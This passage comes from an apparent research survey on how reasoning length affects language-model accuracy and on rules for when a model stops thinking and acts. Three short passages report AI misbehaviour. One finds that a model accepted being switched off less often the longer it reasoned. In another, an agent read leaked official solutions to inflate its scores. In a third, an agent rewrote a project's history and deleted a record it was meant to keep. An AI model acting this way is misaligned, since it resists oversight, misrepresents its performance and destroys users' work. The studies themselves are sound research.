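They did not report how often this happens, but their other results suggest that the problem is smaller than it sounds. The model got about 30% of the questions wrong. If most of those errors had followed a correct first answer, stopping the model at that answer should have removed most of them. Their method for detecting where to stop used 44% fewer tokens but raised accuracy only from 69.5% to 71.2%. The method is imperfect, but if most errors did follow a correct first answer, it would have to have missed most of the errors it was built to prevent.

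Extra reasoning often didn't change the answer. On one AIME problem, Qwen3 generated the answer "perhaps 24", then went over the problem 16 more times and reached the same answer.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, gave two open models 60 AIME problems and controlled how long they reasoned, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached its budget they made it answer. The better model, R1-32B, scored 28.2% at 500 tokens, 55.8% at 12,000 and 54.9% at 16,000. Each problem is worth 1.7 points, so the final drop of 0.9 points is smaller than one changed answer. There is better evidence of a decline on the 198 questions of GPQA, where the same model peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

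They also reported that after about 7,000 tokens, more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But the counts behind this can't be correct as described. Each count is supposed to cover every change between a given budget and 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting budget rises. Instead, the right-to-wrong count grows from 31 at a starting budget of 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000, where it should be zero.

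Their reading of 80 lost answers is more informative. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer. On one counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000, it had decided it was counting some cases twice and changed its answer to 198. So longer reasoning does sometimes lead models to reject correct answers, but neither study reliably estimates how often.

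### Tasks where accuracy falls

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to make longer reasoning reduce accuracy. In one, models had to count the fruits in a prompt that mentioned an apple, an orange and some irrelevant probabilities. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was almost always right without reasoning but only 85–90% accurate when it reasoned at length. With irrelevant computer code in place of the probabilities, its accuracy fell to about 80%. When the researchers asked OpenAI's o3 for more reasoning, it stayed about as accurate on the first version and improved on the second.

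Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor of the real grades, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely corrected this, because the examples provided evidence that the model lacked and couldn't get by reasoning for longer.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. First, they asked the model to reason more or less. Second, they collected five answers to each question without mentioning length, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. Each rank includes an answer to every question, so the longest answers can't be worse just because they come from harder questions. But a model may write more because it has become confused, in which case the extra length didn't cause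 the error.

When DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, chose how long to reason about the fruit question with five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% among its shortest answers to 30% among its longest. There was no such fall when the researchers asked for more reasoning. On logic puzzles, the decline was also clearer when the models set their own length. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the fruit question declined in both designs, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm.

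Longer reasoning can also change a model's stated preferences. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend, and accuracy on four standard sets of arithmetic problems stayed high however long the models reasoned.

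### Agents that predict when they could look

An AI agent that repairs software can run a test or try to predict the result. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li et al., 2025) examined about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to fix bugs in real software projects. A separate model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for how much the agent relied on its own predictions instead of feedback. High-scoring agents kept planning without acting, took several actions without waiting to see whether the first had worked, or stopped because they expected their repair to succeed.

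Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer faults. This is only a correlation, and an agent may start to overthink because it is already stuck. The high scores also didn't come from using more tokens. OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1% of the faults at its high effort setting and 21.0% at its low one, and its average overthinking score was lower at high effort (2.4 against 2.8). The study suggests that agents should not use thinking as a substitute for a quick test, but it doesn't show that they should think less.

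### Stop-now accuracy and the final-answer forecast

Deciding whether a model should stop reasoning at time $t$ requires two probabilities. *Stop-now accuracy*, $s_t$, is the probability that the answer the model would give if stopped at time $t$ is correct. The *final-answer forecast*, $f_t$, is the probability, estimated at time $t$, that the answer it gives after reasoning to the end will be correct. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) calls $s_t$ the model's "commitment" and $f_t$ its "verdict". Stopping improves accuracy when $s_t$ is larger than $f_t$.

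A forecast of whether a run will end with a correct answer isn't enough to decide whether to stop it early. Suppose two runs each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first run and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now would raise the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points in the first run and lower it by 25 in the second, even though the forecast is the same for both.

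Watching the forecast over time doesn't reveal when further reasoning is doing harm either. An accurate forecast is a martingale, meaning that its expected change is always zero. Suppose a model has reached the correct answer but has a 50% chance of abandoning it in the final paragraph. An accurate forecast already accounts for that risk, so it starts at 50% and stays there until that paragraph. Someone watching only the forecast would see nothing wrong, although stopping earlier would have guaranteed a correct answer.

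Stop-now accuracy need not be a martingale, and it should rise if thinking is useful. Suppose a person is about to compute the 87,653rd digit of pi and is certain to get it right. A guess now has a 10% chance of being right, so $s_t$ is 0.1, but the chance that the final answer will be right, $f_t$, is already 1. The calculation will raise stop-now accuracy by 90 percentage points.

The same relation holds in general. When the reasoning ends, the current answer is the final answer, so stop-now accuracy at that point is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected value, judged at time $t$, is therefore $f_t$. Subtracting $s_t$ from both sides gives

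$$f_t - s_t = E_t\big[s_{\text{end}} - s_t\big].$$

The gap $f_t - s_t$ is the total improvement still expected in the answer. Continuing is worthwhile when this gap is greater than $c$, the loss from doing the rest of the reasoning, measured on the same scale. This is Horvitz and colleagues' expected value of computation for the case where only a correct answer counts and the reasoner either stops now or continues to the end.

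### How often does continuing lose a correct answer?

Zhou, Rong and Lin measured the gap in a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), using MATH-500, a standard set of competition math problems. Every 512 tokens, they asked a separate copy of the model for an answer. If an answer was correct within the first 2,048 tokens of a run, they returned to the first point where that happened and let the model continue from there four more times. They chose these points without looking at how the original runs ended.

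This gave 379 points at which the answer was correct, so stopping there would have scored 100%. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, and two or more lost it at only 13.

The losses were concentrated in a few unstable problems. Twelve of the points were from runs that had originally ended wrong, and new continuations from those twelve kept the correct answer 48% of the time, compared with 98% for the others. In a separate set of 2,936 runs, ten of the 367 problems accounted for 40% of the lost answers.

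Even the 3.6 points make stopping look better than it is, because the current answer was correct at all 379 points. A model in ordinary use doesn't know when its answer is correct, and when the answer is wrong, further reasoning can only help.

Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, found a similar pattern in the slightly larger Qwen3-4B. In 88% of its runs on MATH-500, the model reached a correct answer early and kept it at every later check. The answer typically settled about a fifth of the way through the run, so most of the remaining reasoning neither improved nor worsened it. Some answers changed more than once. On a problem about a pie chart, the model reached the correct angle of 107°, changed it to 106°, then returned to 107°.

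Zhou, Rong and Lin also tried to mislead their model. At 90 of the points where it had a correct answer, they inserted a one-sentence false correction, with a wrong answer, into its reasoning. When they stopped the model straight afterwards, it was right only 32% of the time and usually repeated the wrong answer. When they let it continue, it ended up right 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the false correction. This gap of about 60 percentage points was a strong reason to let the model keep reasoning.

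Zhou, Rong and Lin estimated the most a stopping rule could gain by using the correct answers to stop each run at its best checkpoint. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 2.5 for one with 7 billion. These figures are imprecise because they represent only two extra correct answers out of 110 runs and two out of 80. The set of 2,936 runs suggests a slightly higher limit, since 3.4% of them had a correct answer by 2,048 tokens and a wrong one at the end, and a perfect rule would have kept all of those correct answers. No real rule could do as well, because it would have to identify correct answers without having them in advance. The perfect rule's much larger benefit was that it used 39% fewer tokens.

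### How accuracy can fall when no answer gets worse

Suppose a model works on ten problems, six easy and four hard. After 2,000 tokens it has the right answer to all six easy problems and two of the hard ones, so its accuracy is 80%. It then finishes the easy problems and continues with the hard ones. After 4,000 tokens it also has the right answer to a third hard problem. Its accuracy on the four problems it is still working on is now 75%.

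A graph of accuracy among unfinished runs would show a fall from 80% to 75%, although one answer improved and none got worse. The graph would start with all ten problems and end with only the four hard ones. At 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 80% on all ten but 50% on those four, so without the other six, the average is 30 points lower. Accuracy on the four hard problems rose from 50% to 75%, which adds 25 points, for a net fall of 5 points.

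Zhou, Rong and Lin split real accuracy curves in the same way, for six small models on MATH-500 and for one of those models on a harder set of olympiad problems. The R1 models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Some of the results, in percentage points, are below.

| Model | Accuracy among unfinished runs | Change within the same runs | Change in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
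| R1-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B, longer budget | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

The first four rows cover reasoning between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and the last covers 4,096 to 16,384. Wherever accuracy among unfinished runs fell, it fell because the mix of runs still unfinished had changed, and the runs that continued became more accurate on average. The result for the longer budget is less certain because few runs last that long. The confidence interval for the change in those runs' accuracy extends from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 22.

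From this, Zhou, Rong and Lin conclude that the declining curves in earlier work come largely from which runs remain. That is a good explanation when researchers compare short and long runs that the model itself chose to end. In one such comparison, by Zhou, Ling and colleagues, accuracy among runs that R1-32B extended without being forced fell from 54% at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47% at 12,000–16,000. Harder problems probably account for much of that drop.

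But the main curve in *When More Thinking Hurts*, which Zhou, Rong and Lin cite as an example of falling accuracy, doesn't have this flaw. *When More Thinking Hurts* made the models keep reasoning up to every budget on every problem, so no problems dropped out. The decline on GPQA still holds, though it describes models made to continue past the point where they would have finished. Gema and colleagues' results also hold, because they used the same questions at every length. The models that Zhou, Rong and Lin tested had at most 8 billion parameters and did only mathematics, where a model can often check an answer by working it out again. Their results don't show how often a larger model changes a correct answer to a wrong one, or how often any model does so on questions that can't be checked this way.

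### Pictures and puzzles

Models that reason about images seem to lose correct answers more often. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) asked five such models for an answer before they began reasoning and again after every line. Stopping each run at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, compared with about 2 points in the mathematics tests.

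Part of the difference may come from checking so often. If a model switches between two answers and has an even chance of being right at each check, it will almost certainly be right on at least one of ten checks. A rule that stops the model at its first correct answer will count this as a success, even though the model hadn't really solved the problem. Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as the explanation, because luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but the models lost correct answers on only 11% of those, compared with 24% of questions where they wrote their own answers. This makes blind guessing unlikely, but a model can switch between two plausible answers on either kind of question.

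In their results, reasoning also made little difference to accuracy on some tasks. On questions about science diagrams, the model MM-Eureka scored 82.1% without reasoning and 82.8% with it, so reasoning must have spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected. The researchers examined 4,842 answers that reasoning had changed from right to wrong. Most of these errors came from faulty logic or from misreading the picture on a second look, and few came from arithmetic.

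In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen3-8B's reasoning step by step through logic puzzles, planning tasks and a game of combining numbers to make 24. In the number game, the model typically failed by settling on an answer that contained an invalid step, even though a correct answer was already in its working. Steps that didn't follow from what it had established were the main cause of wrong answers on all three tasks, and it seldom caught them when checking its work. Continuing to search or check after finding a full solution was much less harmful. The odds of a wrong answer were less than a tenth as high in runs that did so as in other runs of the same length, though this comparison favours them because many of the other runs may never have found a solution.

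### More effort from the strongest models

Companies now let users choose how much effort a model puts into its reasoning, and tests from 2026 compare the settings. *Chartography* (2026), which tests how well models read professional charts, reports that 11 of 12 model families scored better at a higher effort setting, with a median gain of 4.5 points. The exception, Grok 4.5, lost 0.6 points. *GIM* (2026), which covers several kinds of reasoning, also found large gains for most of the leading models it singled out. Moving Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high effort helped about as much as replacing it with a better model. Gains from medium to high effort were larger on logical and quantitative problems than on spatial problems and general knowledge.

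On some tasks, longer reasoning barely improves accuracy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests whether models can find the right details in an image. Raising OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its second-highest level or above made each question cost nearly 100 times as much, but increased accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Anthropic's Fable 5 became no more accurate when the researchers spent 31 times as much on each question. As with the students' grades, the models had failed to pick up the evidence they needed, and more reasoning couldn't supply it.

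Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, looked at individual tasks as well as averages. On 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at the next level up. At the higher level, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort, but failed eight it had solved. All eight models in the study failed some of these tasks at their highest setting that they solved at their lowest. In one case, a model told to clean up a software project passed at a lower setting, but at maximum effort it rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve.

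Each model did each task only once per setting, so such losses may reflect chance rather than more thinking spoiling good answers. An agent that succeeds four times in five will sometimes succeed at low effort and fail at high effort by luck. When Sun and colleagues analysed four runs per task on another test, these losses occurred about as often as expected by chance. Their results therefore don't show that extra effort made any particular task harder. However, Sun and colleagues also mention a separate comparison of AI agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs, so extra effort doesn't always help.

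Extra effort may also change what an agent does. In one set of software repair tasks, the project files happened to contain the official solutions. GPT-5.6-sol read them in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at very high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the solutions, its success rate at very high effort fell from 77% to 59%, so some of the apparent benefit of thinking longer had come from reading them.

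### Do a model's beliefs drift in a predictable direction?

Many questions, such as whether a moral view is right, have no answer that a researcher can check. But a martingale test can show whether a model's reasoning about them is biased. If the reasoning is unbiased, the model's starting belief shouldn't predict the direction of its next revision.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this on forecasts of real events, debates from an internet forum where people ask others to change their minds, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each stage as a number $b$ between 0 and 1. The researchers then fitted a line,

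$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{earlier}} = M\, b_{\text{earlier}} + \text{constant}.$$

For a martingale, $M$ is zero. If $M$ is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise more than those that start low, so reasoning moves the model further towards the side it already favoured. At $M = 0.1$, for example, a model that starts at 80% rises on average 5 percentage points more in one step than one that starts at 30%.

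He and colleagues tested six models with three sets of instructions on each of the three kinds of question. When the models reasoned on their own, $M$ was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for the forum debates. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

Random errors by GPT-4o are unlikely to explain this. If it accidentally scored a starting belief too high, its next score would usually be lower, which would make $M$ negative. But the models may have held their views firmly from the start and stated them cautiously at first, so that only their wording changed.

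Predictable drift means the earlier belief was too moderate or the later one is too extreme. The forecasts suggest the latter, because combinations with more drift also made less accurate predictions. With no drift, the models did slightly better than always predicting 50%, and at $M = 0.04$ they did worse. A user of such a model would have reason to distrust its final confidence, particularly when it has become more certain of its first impression. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and He and colleagues didn't systematically study models trained to reason at length. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a different process, in which a model answers the same question repeatedly and each answer depends on the ones before.

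Recent open models show some sign of the same habit. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested them on interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to tell people from machines. In 68% of the attempts examined, the model formed a wrong belief within its first two steps. Sometimes it later worked out the correct solution and then went back to its first belief. Invented observations appeared in 58% of the shortest quarter of each model's attempts and 85% of the longest quarter. Harder puzzles may produce both longer reasoning and more invention, so the length may not be the cause. But a model that invents evidence for a wrong first answer can become very sure of it, and more reasoning of the same kind is then unlikely to reverse the mistake.

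## What rule should tell a language model to stop and act?

In the small models that researchers have tested on competition mathematics, a perfect stopping rule would raise accuracy by only about two percentage points but use almost 40% fewer tokens. So most stopping rules aim to save computation without losing correct answers. To weigh accuracy against computation, someone has to decide how much accuracy each saved token is worth.

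### The price of a token

Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, score a run by whether its answer is correct, minus a charge for its length:

$$r = A - \lambda L.$$

$A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. If $\lambda$ is 0.00001, another thousand tokens add a penalty of 0.01, so they are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point.

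The model can also decide again after every step, as Hansen and Zilberstein's route planner did, but with a penalty for tokens instead of time. It should stop once the accuracy it would get by stopping now is at least as high as the score it can expect from continuing, after subtracting the penalty for the extra tokens.

The right value of $\lambda$ is the cost of a token divided by how much more a correct answer is worth to the user than a wrong one. If a million tokens cost $10 and a correct answer is worth $1 more, $\lambda$ is 0.00001. If a correct answer is worth $100 more, $\lambda$ should be a hundred times smaller, and the model should reason for longer.

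In Ehab and colleagues' method, the user specifies how many tokens an extra percentage point of accuracy is worth. Commercial models usually offer effort levels instead, such as low, medium and high. A developer who picks "high" gets more reasoning but doesn't set that tradeoff. Within a level, the model still determines how long it reasons about each question, because it ends its reasoning by generating a special token.

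### Confidence and agreement

One rule is to stop when the model is confident enough. The DEER method interrupts the reasoning at points where the model seems about to change direction, prompts the model for a trial answer, and ends the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. This requires no training, but the trial answers also use tokens.

Another approach is to stop when successive answers agree. This resembles Lewis's advice to stop when an estimate is resilient. It has the same weakness, because a model can repeat a wrong answer many times before it finds the mistake. Researchers can reduce the problem by training on completed runs, which show whether an answer that looked settled later changed.

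Brown and colleagues did this with Settle. They collected 1,000 runs on 50 maths problems and had the model answer at up to 40 points in each. They labelled a point "stop" if every later answer in the run agreed with the one given there, and "continue" otherwise. Then they trained the model to raise the probability of its end-of-reasoning token at "stop" points and lower it at "continue" points, with a penalty for changing its other predictions. Without the penalty, the model produced repeated end tokens or no final answer, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

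The labels don't depend on whether an answer is correct, so the model also learns to stop at wrong answers that more reasoning wouldn't have changed. That is sensible if the only alternative is to continue the same reasoning.

The table compares several methods for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to the end | 93.9% | 4,829 |
| DEER, the better of two standard settings | 94.8% | 3,153 |
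| Separate controller trained on stable answers | 90.5% | 4,038 |
| Settle, cautious setting | 94.4% | 2,904 |
| Settle, quicker setting | 93.6% | 2,355 |

Some methods score higher than full reasoning partly because a run counts as wrong if it reaches the 16,000-token limit without an answer. If those runs have to answer at the limit, full reasoning scores 95.2% and the cautious version of Settle 94.7%.

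DEER did well here, but its interruptions took time. On 100 problems run in batches of 32, it took 521 seconds, compared with 324 for full reasoning and 302 for Settle. Settle used far fewer tokens than full reasoning but took only about 7% less time. When the computer handled one problem at a time, Settle cut the typical wait from 13.3 seconds to 7.7.

Settle learned more than how to write less. When Brown and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the same runs cut off at the first stable answer, it used about 2,350 tokens but scored 87.5%, six points below the quicker version of Settle. However, Settle's tendency to stop early didn't suit every task. On Minerva, a set of science and engineering problems, it used 49% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 48.2% to 44.5%.

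### Does a model already have a signal that it is done?

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that a reasoning model can detect when to stop, but that the usual way of generating text, which picks tokens partly at random along a single line of reasoning, hides this ability. They kept several lines of reasoning going at once and repeatedly discarded those with the lowest average probability per token. On 100 maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 92% with this search, using 2,609 tokens on average, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens with ordinary sampling.

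When a surviving line reached a possible ending, the end-of-reasoning token was usually the most probable next token. Ranking lines by the probability of the latest token alone often ended the search too early, and accuracy fell to 79%.

They then used a version of the search in training. For each problem, the model learned from six ordinary attempts and two found by the search. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0% and the average length fell from 3,871 tokens to 2,141. Ordinary training, with eight sampled attempts per problem, reached 92.0% with an average of 3,219 tokens.

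These results show that the model gives high probability to short, correct solutions that random sampling often misses, but not that it can identify when to stop partway through a line of reasoning. Brown and colleagues came closer to testing that by comparing pairs of points equally far into Qwen3-4B's runs. The current answer was correct at both points but would stay correct at only one. The untrained model gave its end token a higher probability at the point where the answer would stay correct about half the time, no better than chance. After training with Settle, it did so about 70% of the time.

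### Why a confidence threshold can fail

Suppose a model is equally likely to be in a promising state or a stuck one. In both, its current answer has a 60% chance of being right, and another step incurs a penalty of 0.1. That step will raise the chance to 90% in the promising state but leave it at 60% in the stuck one.

| Rule | Promising state | Stuck state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
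| Take one more step in both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Continue only in the promising state | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |

No confidence threshold can produce the bottom row, because the model is 60% confident in both states. A threshold of 60% or less stops it in both, and a higher one makes it continue in both. The middle row assumes that the model must stop after one step. Without that limit, the stuck model would never reach an 80% threshold and would keep using tokens. After three wasted steps, the average falls to 0.55, which is worse than stopping at once.

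Ehab and colleagues prove that the best rule can outscore the best fixed threshold by any factor, even when the threshold rule is given the exact chance that the current answer is right. Their proof uses answers that are almost certainly wrong. Suppose a model is in either a promising state or a stuck state, its current answer has a 1% chance of being right in both, and each further token lowers the score by 0.1. In the promising state, one more token makes the answer certain to be right. In the stuck state, continuing uses nine tokens and ends with a wrong answer. Continuing only in the promising state scores 0.455 on average, while the best threshold scores 0.01. Lowering the 1% toward zero makes the ratio between these scores arbitrarily large.

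The theorem doesn't establish how often such cases occur, but it does show that a threshold leaves out how much the answer is likely to improve with more reasoning.

### Learning when to continue

To train a rule that takes this into account, Ehab and colleagues had a model reason to the end on about 40,000 maths problems. They forced an answer after every paragraph of reasoning and graded it to get the score for stopping there. Then, without changing the original model, they trained a small add-on called OS-Pruner to choose the stopping points with the highest expected score for a given penalty per token.

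With a 7-billion-parameter model, OS-Pruner used 59% fewer tokens on easy school arithmetic, and accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.0%. On AIME problems it used only 7% fewer, and accuracy fell from 48.0% to 47.1%. OS-Pruner had learned to let the model reason longer where reasoning was more useful.

Ehab and colleagues also trained a classifier of the same design to predict whether the current answer was right, and stopped the reasoning when the classifier's confidence passed a threshold. On MATH-500, this method used 2,247 tokens and scored 76.9%, while OS-Pruner used 1,325 and scored 78.1%. But they only tried thresholds between 70% and 90%, and a lower one might have saved more tokens. With a stronger 20-billion-parameter model, OS-Pruner did no better overall than FlashThink, which uses a second language model to judge whether the reasoning is sufficient.

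OS-Pruner needs separate training for each token price. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, avoid this with a method called BELT, which first predicts what will happen and only then takes the price into account. It estimates four probabilities from the model's internal activity:

- that the current answer is right (stop-now accuracy)
- that the answer at the end will be right (the final-answer forecast)
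- that a correct answer will be available at some later point
- that the current answer is the same as the final one

None of these four predictions depends on the price of a token, so when the price changes, an ordinary processor can quickly fit a new stopping rule to them. The rule seldom stops early when the price is low, but at high prices it stops when finishing the reasoning is unlikely to improve on the current answer.

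On five sets of maths problems unlike those used in training, BELT saved 41% of the tokens for one model and 51% for another without lowering accuracy. OS-Pruner saved 26% and 46%, although the 26% varied greatly between training runs. Ni and colleagues also fitted a rule that used only stop-now accuracy and the length of the reasoning so far. When they allowed accuracy to fall by one percentage point, using BELT's features saved 9 to 17 percentage points more tokens than that rule did. So the information a confidence threshold ignores helps on ordinary problems too, though far less than in the theorem's extreme cases.

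### When one threshold is enough

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, study a different kind of task, in which a model writes a program and then repeatedly revises it. They prove that the best rule is to stop once the program's score reaches a certain level, which is the same after every round. An automatic test scores each version from 0 to 1 for correctness, speed and memory use, and the system keeps the best version so far.

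The proof relies on four conditions:

- The chances of improvement depend only on the current score.
- The score never falls, because the system keeps the best version.
- A better program now leads to at least as good a program after the next round.
- The expected improvement from another round shrinks as the score rises.

Under these conditions, if another round isn't worthwhile now, no later round will be. The promising and stuck states break the first condition, because they have the same score but different prospects. A model reasoning about an exam question also has no test for whether its answer is correct, and it may abandon a correct one.

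The threshold rises with the stakes. Suppose each round of revision costs one cent and closes a fifth of the gap between the current score and a perfect one. If a perfect program is worth $1 more than a useless one, the model should stop at a score of 0.95, where the next round would add exactly one cent of value. If a perfect program is worth 10 cents more, the model should stop at 0.5. If it is worth only one cent more, the model shouldn't revise the program at all.

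Hammar and colleagues used 50 programming tasks to estimate how three commercial models improve with each round, then tested the resulting thresholds on 50 other tasks. Each round cost between a quarter of a cent and one cent, based on the providers' charges. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. Stopping at the fitted thresholds scored better than stopping after any set number of rounds from one to six, for all three models and all four values the researchers assigned to a better program. The proof assumes the fitted curves are exact, so it doesn't guarantee that a single threshold is optimal for real models, but the tests suggest that one works well when a reliable score is available.

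### Agents that stop thinking and act

An agent has to decide how long to think before every action. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) studied agents in two simulations. In WebShop, an agent searches a shop and buys a product that matches a request. In ScienceWorld, it carries out science tasks by typing commands.

Their method, StreamStop, uses a small language model to read the agent's reasoning as it appears. To train it, they recorded the agent's reasoning before each action and checked, every 16 tokens, which action the agent would take if it had to act at once. StreamStop learned to stop the reasoning when that action was likely to match the one the agent would take after reasoning in full. Each further 16 tokens of reasoning reduced StreamStop's reward by a fixed percentage.

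In WebShop, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 43.0% of the time with full reasoning and 13.2% with none. With StreamStop, it succeeded 42.8% of the time and used 42% fewer reasoning tokens than with full reasoning. A fixed limit that used about the same number of tokens as StreamStop reached 39.0%. StreamStop had no such advantage in ScienceWorld, where it reached 50.8% with 23,680 tokens per task, while a fixed limit reached 50.1% with 12,562.

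In one case, the agent was looking for a hoodie under $70. If stopped after 224 tokens of thinking, it would have opened the page of a likely product. If stopped after 352 or 448, it would have moved to the next page of results. After 2,271 tokens, it returned to its first choice, so stopping at 224 would have led to the same action.

Ni and colleagues applied BELT, which they had trained only on maths, to agents in two text games. In ScienceWorld, it removed 85% of the agents' reasoning without lowering the average score. In ALFWorld, a household game, reasoning raised the success rate from 4.5% to 33.6% and was much harder to shorten safely. Their best version removed 20% of the reasoning without lowering the success rate, but that figure is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way. An agent that has learned to stop early in one setting may therefore act too soon in another.

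### What the token price leaves out

StreamStop's reward depends on matching the action that full reasoning would produce, and a match counts the same whether the agent is opening a page or making a purchase. OS-Pruner and BELT likewise score every correct answer as 1 and every wrong answer as 0. Equal scoring is reasonable for a maths exam but can lead to serious mistakes when an agent deletes files or pays bills.

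Suppose an agent must delete one of two folders to free disk space. It is 97% sure which one the user no longer needs. Another 5,000 tokens of thinking would raise this to 99% and cost 5 cents. It could also ask the user, who knows the answer but would lose $5 worth of time. The table shows the expected cost of each option.

| Loss from a wrong deletion | Delete now | Think, then delete | Ask first |
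|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.03 | $0.06 | $5 |
| $10 | $0.30 | $0.15 | $5 |
| $10,000 | $300 | $100.05 | $5 |

A token price of 0.00001 is right for the top row, where a mistake costs $1. The 5,000 tokens then cost 0.05 but raise the chance of a correct choice by 0.02, so the agent deletes a folder at once. An agent that used the same price in the bottom row would save 5 cents on tokens but give up a $200 reduction in its expected loss.

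Lowering the token price to zero would make the agent think for longer, but the agent would still delete a folder when doing so had a 1% chance of destroying $10,000 worth of work. It won't ask first at any token price, because the formula only chooses between thinking and acting. An effort setting has the same limitation. The designer has to add asking as a separate option, with its own cost.

In this example, asking is best if a wrong deletion would cost more than $495. That figure assumes the agent is right 99% of the time when it is 99% sure. If it is right only 90% of the time, asking is best when a wrong deletion would cost more than about $50. A model's reasoning can push it further towards the view it already favoured, so anyone who relies on its confidence to decide when to ask should first check that confidence against its record on similar decisions.

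An agent sometimes has better safeguards than asking the user. It could open both folders, which might settle the question for a fraction of a cent. It could also move one of them to an archive, which can be undone, and keep thinking before it frees the space. If the user is asleep and the disk is about to fill up, waiting for a reply may do more harm than a small mistake. A person who gets a hundred requests a day may also start to approve them without reading them, so the agent should ask only when asking could prevent a large loss.

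Ni and colleagues say they haven't evaluated BELT for safety-critical decisions. Its separation of predictions from token penalties could still be useful there, because a designer could set a high penalty per token for searches and a very low one for payments without training a new predictor. The agent would also need information about how bad each kind of mistake is, since deleting a valuable folder, unlike keeping a useless one, destroys the user's work.

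### Do models respond to the stakes?

A model might learn to judge for itself how much thought a decision deserves. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models with a reward based on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$ and a piece of reasoning $z$, the reward was

$$R = \log P(y \mid x, z) - \log P(y \mid x) - \gamma\,\ell(z).$$

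The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability for the correct answer. The last term penalizes the reasoning's length, $\ell(z)$. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question and was trained on those with above-average rewards, and the process was repeated.

The trained models used 23% to 32% fewer tokens than models trained only to reach correct answers, and were slightly more accurate. They also learned to adjust to difficulty, writing up to 50% less on questions that the original model could answer without reasoning than on those it couldn't.

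The models could not learn from this reward to adjust to the stakes, because the penalty for length and the value of a correct answer were the same for every question. The reward is also logarithmic, so raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, even though the second improvement is worth fifty times as much to someone who needs the right answer.

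In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to stakes they can see. They gave seven models maths exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions and a single token budget for the whole exam. In one version, they randomly assigned each question a value between 1 and 15 points. They told the models to get the highest total score and let them answer the questions in any order or skip some.

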